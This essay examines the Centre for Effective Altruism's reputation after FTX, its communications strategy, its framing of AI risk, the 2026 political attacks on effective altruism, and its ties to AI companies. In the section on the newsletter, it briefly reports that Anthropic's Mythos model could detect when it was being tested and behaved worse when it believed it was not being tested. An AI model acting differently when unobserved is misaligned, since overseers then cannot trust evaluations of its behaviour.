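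Zach and Oscar acknowledge that CEA's efforts to improve the brand outside the community "have not yet translated into impactful outcomes", which is fair after a year spent mostly on recruitment. Tess Newton Palmer, who leads marketing and communications, wrote in 2026 that CEA had since hired a media manager, a content lead, a social media specialist, a podcast producer and a marketer, many of them in the previous few months. If nobody has left, CEA now has about as many communications staff as it had wanted to have by the end of 2025.

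### Surveys of EA's reputation

The surveys suggest that FTX harmed EA's reputation less than many people in the movement feared, but they provide little evidence about the people whose opinions matter most to CEA. West (2023) compiled the early results in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* In December 2022, a month after the collapse, Rethink Priorities surveyed people in the EA community. FTX had reduced their satisfaction with EA by 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. About 47 per cent agreed that the community had responded well so far, and 21 per cent disagreed. Most still trusted EA organisations, but over 30 per cent had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders.

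Concern was lower at universities. In May 2023 CEA asked some organisers of student groups, "How worried are you about how your group is perceived on campus?" The average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect from it. Organisers aren't a representative sample of students, though, and those whose groups had already closed would not have been included.

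Hashim wrote in 2023 that polls showed no fall in the public's opinion of EA after FTX, but that opinion might have fallen among people who had heard of both. Hashim suspected that this group included many journalists and politicians. If few people know about EA, the national average will barely change even when most of those who followed the scandal have turned against it.

Rethink Priorities polled the public again between February and April 2025. Among people familiar with EA, sentiment was largely positive and similar to 2024, according to Zach and Oscar, who give no percentages, sample size or question wording. They don't claim much credit for this, which fits the timing, since CEA published its strategy midway through the polling and launched the new website after it ended. Robinson and Howie had already concluded from earlier research that few people know or understand EA, so opinions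 of it are not yet settled. That is encouraging for CEA, but it would also make it easier for opponents to change people's minds. The poll also predates the political attacks of 2026.

None of these surveys measures journalists, politicians or major donors separately, so the evidence about these groups is mostly anecdotal. A journalist told Robinson in early 2025 that they wanted to write that EA wasn't dead, but had no data to support it. The job candidates who hesitate to work for CEA because of its reputation are also some evidence, since these professionals probably know more about EA than most people in a national poll.

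### Besceli's objection

Besceli, who returned to CEA in 2025 to manage grants and left in March 2026, thinks better communications can't solve the main problem. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* argues that CEA treats FTX as something that happened to EA, when it also happened within EA. Many of EA's leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, and Besceli thinks people were at least partly right to lose trust in EA as a result. Better communications can help a movement with a poor image, but Besceli argues that regaining trust requires becoming more trustworthy, by improving governance, transparency and accountability. Besceli thinks this is especially important in EA, where people often defer to leaders and experts because nobody can work out everything alone. Besceli praises Robinson's account of the lessons from EV, but thinks CEA gives such work lower priority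 than growth and the brand.

Besceli also objects to CEA's aim of "honest and positive messaging". When something true and important reflects badly on EA, CEA can't be both positive and complete. Besceli expects a positive story to drive away people who care most about the truth, and to make it harder for the movement to notice its own faults.

One commenter agreed that EA's leaders should have done more to hold people accountable after FTX, but didn't see what this had to do with community building. Another, who had worked at CEA for eight months in 2024 and 2025, said that FTX had shaken the staff badly and that some still seemed scarred. This commenter saw the distress as a sign of how seriously staff took trust, and argued that EA had suffered from "1 bad actor" and should get back to work, and that positive messages were appropriate for newcomers. Others sided with Besceli, including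 one who thought that too much concern with appearances might itself look deceptive. CEA's growth lead also replied, but only about growth, and said explicitly that they were not speaking for the brand work.

The "1 bad actor" reply is a good answer to anyone who blames the whole movement for the fraud, but a poor one to Besceli, who asks why so many people in EA promoted Bankman-Fried. CEA has a better defence than its supporters offered, because EV replaced its boards and tightened its checks on donors well before CEA began its public work on the brand. But CEA has explained these changes mainly to Forum readers, and the introductory essay on its website still doesn't mention FTX. CEA could answer much of Besceli's second objection by adding a few plain sentences there about what went wrong and what has changed.

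### *The Altruists*

Netflix has since brought FTX to a much larger audience. Its eight-part drama about Bankman-Fried and his colleague and former girlfriend Caroline Ellison, *The Altruists*, premiered on 19 November 2026, according to TV Guide's *The Altruists Review* (2026). CEA's progress report on 2025 had named the series as a likely occasion for responding to the press, and early in 2026 its media relations lead told Forum users that the team was planning for it. Newton Palmer later listed these preparations first among the team's projects.

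Forum users disagreed about how much to do. One warned that silence could look evasive and a defensive response could make things worse. Another doubted that the series would matter much because they thought people don't care very much about Netflix shows. A contributor to *About The Altruists the Netflix series on FTX* suggested sending reporters and film critics a guide to EA's ideas in launch week, creating web pages for viewers who searched for the people in the story, and paying influencers to discuss it. The first two ideas fit CEA's strategy well. Paying influencers would be risky because EA's critics already suspect it of managing its image.

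The series got decent reviews, but Roberts reports that people who know the crypto industry attacked it for making Bankman-Fried and Ellison look like misguided idealists. It shows the founder of the rival exchange Binance pressing them into a criminal scheme, though there is no evidence that this happened. Don Wilson, who runs the trading firm DRW, complained that the series should have highlighted "the effective altruist ethos" that he thinks drove their crimes. This is awkward for CEA, because defending the series' kinder portrait would seem to excuse a fraud, while joining the critics would mean siding with people who blame EA for the crime.

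Ten days before the premiere, Robinson told AFP, in an interview carried by eNCA, that the recent scrutiny of EA was a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now". It is not clear what CEA has said publicly since the premiere. CEA will soon have another chance to open up, since Amazon is due to release a documentary about Bankman-Fried.

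## How CEA presents AI risk

Most of the scrutiny Robinson welcomed was about AI. CEA's website makes a fairly careful argument about AI, but visitors have to read some way into a long essay to find it.

### What the website says

AI alignment is the third of the five problems in *Effective altruism in depth*. The term means getting AI systems to keep furthering human values even when they are at least as capable as people. CEA acknowledges in the same text that people in EA often choose issues that seem "counterintuitive, obscure or exaggerated", and gives AI alignment as an example.

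The argument starts from the leading AI companies' goal of building AI that is at least as good as people at every task. Expert surveys and other arguments suggest that they will more likely than not succeed this century, and many forecasters expect it within a decade. Standard economic models imply that technological progress could then speed up dramatically, with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. The two main dangers in the essay are that a tiny elite could gain extreme power, and that people could lose control of AI systems and end up with as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. Only a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds of thousands or even millions of people work on making AI more powerful.

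The essay links to surveys, forecasts and economic models but gives few numbers from them. It often hedges with "could" and "might", and it acknowledges that a few paragraphs can't make the whole case. It gives a price for saving a child's life with bednets, but a few paragraphs later it doesn't give even a rough estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. It also leaves out sceptics' arguments and the danger that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI, which could happen without anyone losing control of it.

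CEA is more cautious in *Frequent questions & honest objections*, its page of short answers for newcomers. The page lists AI with pandemics, climate change and nuclear war under global catastrophic risks, the last of three broad cause areas. CEA calls many approaches to AI "more speculative", because nobody can be sure how the technology will develop. It also credits Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) with working to make AI safety a mainstream concern. Success would weaken the claim that the problem is neglected. CEA says charity recommendations should shift if animal welfare ever stopped being neglected, and it could usefully say the same about AI.

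The landing page, *Find the best ways to help others*, mentions AI once. It lists 340,000 lives saved and millions of hens freed from cages, then refers to policies "to make AI safer". That is very little for the cause that, by Robinson's own account, gets the most emphasis in EA. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of marketing itself as evidence-based charity for the global poor and then turning to AI doom. CEA is fairly open about its interest in AI. It runs a Transformative AI Fund and gives the subject a full section of the essay. But someone who spends a minute on the landing page would not guess how much of the movement's attention goes to AI.

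### The newsletter in 2016 and 2026

The newsletter covered AI long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but mostly as a research topic. The July 2016 issue, kept in the Centre for Effective Altruism's archive, highlighted a list of common mistakes in EA, an article on growing meat from cells, and the technical paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The volunteers who ran the newsletter stressed that scientists from Google, Stanford and Berkeley had worked on the paper, and that two of its authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were "EAs". Six months earlier, the newsletter had linked to an article arguing that it was not too early to work on AI safety.

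By April 2026 Amodei was running Anthropic, and the company's decision to hold back its Mythos model was the newsletter's main story. Toby described what the model could do and how it behaved, without needing to persuade subscribers that the subject was respectable. Mythos seemed better aligned than Anthropic's earlier models, but it could detect whether it was being tested 78 per cent of the time, and it behaved worse when it concluded that it wasn't.

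The newsletter's titles have also begun to mention AI, which appeared in six of the twelve in both 2023 and 2024, but in none of the first three in 2025. CEA's sign-up page shows the August, September and October 2026 issues, and two of the three titles begin with "Rogue AI". The October title is entirely about AI and describes reporting by AI labs as "still too slow". That issue came out after the Trump administration's attacks on EA in September, so CEA evidently did not respond by playing down AI.

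### The handbook dispute

Critics have accused CEA of saying too much about AI as well as too little. In 2018 it published the second edition of the *EA Handbook*, a collection of essays for newcomers. The book gave AI far more space than any other cause and included little about why many people in EA preferred global health or animal welfare. In surveys at the time, community members still chose global poverty as the top cause more often than any other. Critics complained that CEA was passing off its staff's longtermist views as those of the movement.

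Joey Savoie, a founder of the organisation Charity Entrepreneurship, wrote a post that summer about how well EA's institutions represented its members. According to the September 2018 newsletter, CEA published its thinking on representativeness partly in response. CEA later listed the handbook among its mistakes. It accepted that it had presented the book as representing EA as a whole when the contents represented the views of some of its staff, and that it should have changed either the contents or the description.

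This was a good answer, because a survey of members is good evidence of what people in EA believe, which is what the handbook claimed to describe. A survey can't show which problem matters most, though, and CEA was free to publish a case for longtermism. The current handbook has a chapter on AI, *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*, which opens with the cautious statement that transformative AI "may well be developed this century". The chapter also covers "s-risks", the possibility of suffering on an enormous scale, which the introductory essay leaves out.

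### Whether AI work should carry the EA name

In 2023 Hashim, then CEA's head of communications, spent much of his time on AI communications that did not mention EA. Attention to AI safety was growing very quickly after ChatGPT, and he thought the next six months might be a rare chance to influence policy. He was unsure how the EA name affected AI safety, but his best guess was "neutral-to-harmful", and he wanted a coalition without it.

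There was a good case for this. FTX had made the EA name a liability with some of the people Hashim wanted to reach, and people can worry about AI without agreeing with EA about charity or farm animals. Others in the movement were coming to similar conclusions. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They felt that EA had pointed them to the right problem and that they had no further use for its ideas. They also thought a niche philosophy would hinder the large political alliances they needed. *The soul of EA is in trouble* calls this a dangerous path.

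CEA could have become an AI organisation itself. Its board was open to other directions when it was hiring a new chief executive, but Robinson chose a principles-first approach, promoting EA's general principles rather than a single cause area. He recommitted CEA to this approach in 2024 and kept it in the strategy for 2025 and 2026. Robinson and Howie argue that no other set of principles has the same potential to solve the world's most pressing problems, and point out that people in EA were warning about pandemics and AI years before most others. If these principles helped people notice AI risk early, they may also help them notice the next neglected problem. An organisation built around AI would be less likely to look for that problem, and would have less to offer people who mainly want to fight malaria or factory farming.

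In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill argues that EA should help society through the arrival of AGI, including by working on neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of human power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. He rejects the alternatives of letting EA fade away or returning it to its classic causes. His approach could keep EA's principles at the centre, but it would make it harder for CEA to convince outsiders that EA is about more than AI.

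CEA promoted the principles of effective altruism, while many of the people working on AI safety stopped using the name. This division of labour depended on outsiders accepting that effective altruism and AI safety were separate.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In mid-September 2026 several prominent figures in AI, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, warned about the technology's dangers, and some called for slower development. President Trump replied that such fears were a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over."

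Trump's officials have attacked EA by name. An account belonging to the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and used to be his "AI czar", said that organisations linked to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military. According to eNCA, a White House memo accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". It is less clear whether Trump has attacked EA by name himself. When someone on the EA Forum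 asked whether he had shared the department's slogan, nobody produced an example.

The administration says it objects because AI safety rules would let China get ahead. Nolan and Forlini see the attacks as a way to discredit the public's broader worries about AI before those worries lead to legislation. If they are right, CEA can't end the attacks by explaining EA better, because the attacks are meant to prevent regulation.

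The episode showed weaknesses in both courses CEA had considered. Declining to become an AI organisation didn't keep CEA out of an argument about AI, because officials attacked the whole movement. The "shrimp" line, which used EA's work on animals to discredit EA's warnings about AI, also suggests that Hashim had a point.

But leaving out the EA name doesn't give much protection either. Sacks also attacked Humans First, an AI safety advocacy group, as a "censorship power play" by effective altruists, and shared a blog post titled "Built to Deceive". A member of the group who is also in EA called this a misrepresentation. Even so, such accusations are easier to believe when an AI group keeps quiet about its links to EA. Separate organisations that are open about those links would probably be safest, though no arrangement would satisfy people who oppose AI regulation altogether.

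Some of the coverage was kinder. *The Economist* put EA on its cover, and in October a Croatian newspaper reprinted the magazine's *Ovaj pokret prva je velika ideja 21. stoljeća* ("This movement is the first big idea of the 21st century", 2026). According to its introduction, EA has few followers but has attracted a generation of exceptionally talented young people who got rich from cryptocurrency and AI. One person in EA, commenting on the Forum page *Arthur Malone's quick takes*, found the attention "pretty surreal" but was grateful that the ideas had caught on.

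### CEA's answer, and calls for a stronger one

CEA seems to have said little in public at first. Its media relations manager wrote on the Forum that the communications team was "taking this situation seriously", and invited a worried member to email for details. Robinson gave AFP a fuller answer in November, almost two months after the department's post. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," he said, and CEA could do better at explaining how EA handles hard questions. He thought it "would be false to say EA is AI safety". He also said EA was "on an up right now", citing attendance at an October conference in New York.

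This is a good answer to people who are confused about EA, but a weaker one to Sacks, who objects to the regulation that many people in EA want and would probably still object if he understood the movement perfectly. In the remarks AFP quoted, Robinson neither replied to the officials directly nor defended AI regulation. That fits both the principles-first policy and CEA's long-standing preference for explaining EA in its own terms rather than rebutting critics point by point.

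Others in the movement wanted much more. *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* called this EA's "most serious PR crisis in history" and asked whether CEA and the other large EA organisations were "asleep at the wheel". The writer, a political conservative, didn't expect to win over Trump or Sacks, but thought some conservative commentators had turned against EA while knowing little about it and might still change their minds.

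Many of the replies were calmer. One user pointed out that EA's Wikipedia page views had risen much less than after FTX's collapse, and had already dropped a lot within the month. The author answered that Trump's supporters on X were not the sort of people to look EA up. Page views do seem a poor measure here, because the worry was that people would form a low opinion of EA without looking it up. Other users thought that a response would only prolong the attacks. One suspected that some of EA's leaders welcomed the attacks, because they might attract young people on the left. The author thought this a very bad strategy for a movement that had tried for 15 years to stay nonpartisan. That seems right, at least for AI, where lasting legislation will probably need votes from both parties. Staying nonpartisan will also be hard, because 70 per cent of people in EA leaned left in a 2024 survey that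 Nolan and Forlini cite.

The most practical criticism was that CEA spends too little on marketing and communications. One commenter estimated that it spent about 4 per cent of its 2025 budget on them, or $0.8–0.9 million, roughly the same amount as in 2023. The commenter suggested 10 to 15 per cent, similar to the share 80,000 Hours spends on marketing, with most of the increase coming from the events budget. CEA has said that it struggles to find the right people, so the commenter proposed using agencies and contractors. CEA's communications spending has probably risen in 2026, since it has hired several communications staff.

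There seems to be no published poll on EA itself since the attacks began, so it is hard to say how much they have harmed it. In a *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini report, 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and concern about AI seems to have grown during the administration's campaign. The attacks evidently haven't reassured people about AI. But prominent people in the industry were also warning about AI in the same weeks, and people can fear AI and still dislike EA.

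### Which causes get the money

To support his claim that EA is about more than AI, Robinson told AFP that global health had received much more money than AI "for many years". GiveWell has directed $2.6 billion to health and development programmes over its lifetime, according to CEA's page of answers. Coefficient Giving (2026) reported in its January newsletter that it would renew and increase its funding for GiveWell.

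Donations to AI safety are harder to add up because there doesn't seem to be a current total that covers the same range of donors. Robinson's claim is very plausible for the movement's history as a whole, but GiveWell's total isn't enough to confirm it for 2026. The claim also depends on whom he counts as an effective altruist. More than 150,000 people have donated through GiveWell's research, and many of them may never have thought of themselves as effective altruists. Donations also exclude the salaries that AI companies pay to people from EA who work on safety. Measuring by donations therefore favors Robinson's claim, but it could soon favor it less. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, predicts that Anthropic's stock market flotation will bring EA billions of dollars. Torres is a hostile critic, but a flotation could certainly turn Anthropic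 staff into donors, and some of them would presumably give to AI safety.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a different complaint, that EA's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. One of its examples is the fundraising body Manifund, which recently hired Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's convicted colleague. Large sums also go to bednets and other health programmes, so the complaint is more plausible for AI safety than for EA giving as a whole. In AI safety, EA donors often pay the salaries of other people in EA.

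### Ties to AI companies

Sacks accuses EA of holding AI companies back, but other critics think it is too close to them to do so. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) also argues that the movement has become too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) claims that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

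EA has real ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, now distances himself from EA. Scribner writes that neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist, although the newsletter called Dario one in 2016. CEA's own introductory essay includes helping to start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its examples of what EA has done.

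CEA presents those teams as an achievement. There is a case for that, because someone has to make the most advanced systems safer and outsiders often can't study them properly. Williams worries that people who depend on the companies for salaries, or expect donations from their shareholders, will be reluctant to support rules that would stop the companies. A person could do useful safety work and still be reluctant to support such rules.

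It is not clear whether CEA has replied to Williams. The newsletter offers a partial answer, since it has warned subscribers about Anthropic's good publicity and criticised AI labs for slow reporting. But the April item on Mythos did not mention that the co-founder of CEA's main funder works at Anthropic, which subscribers would have wanted to know when deciding how far to trust the newsletter's account of the company.
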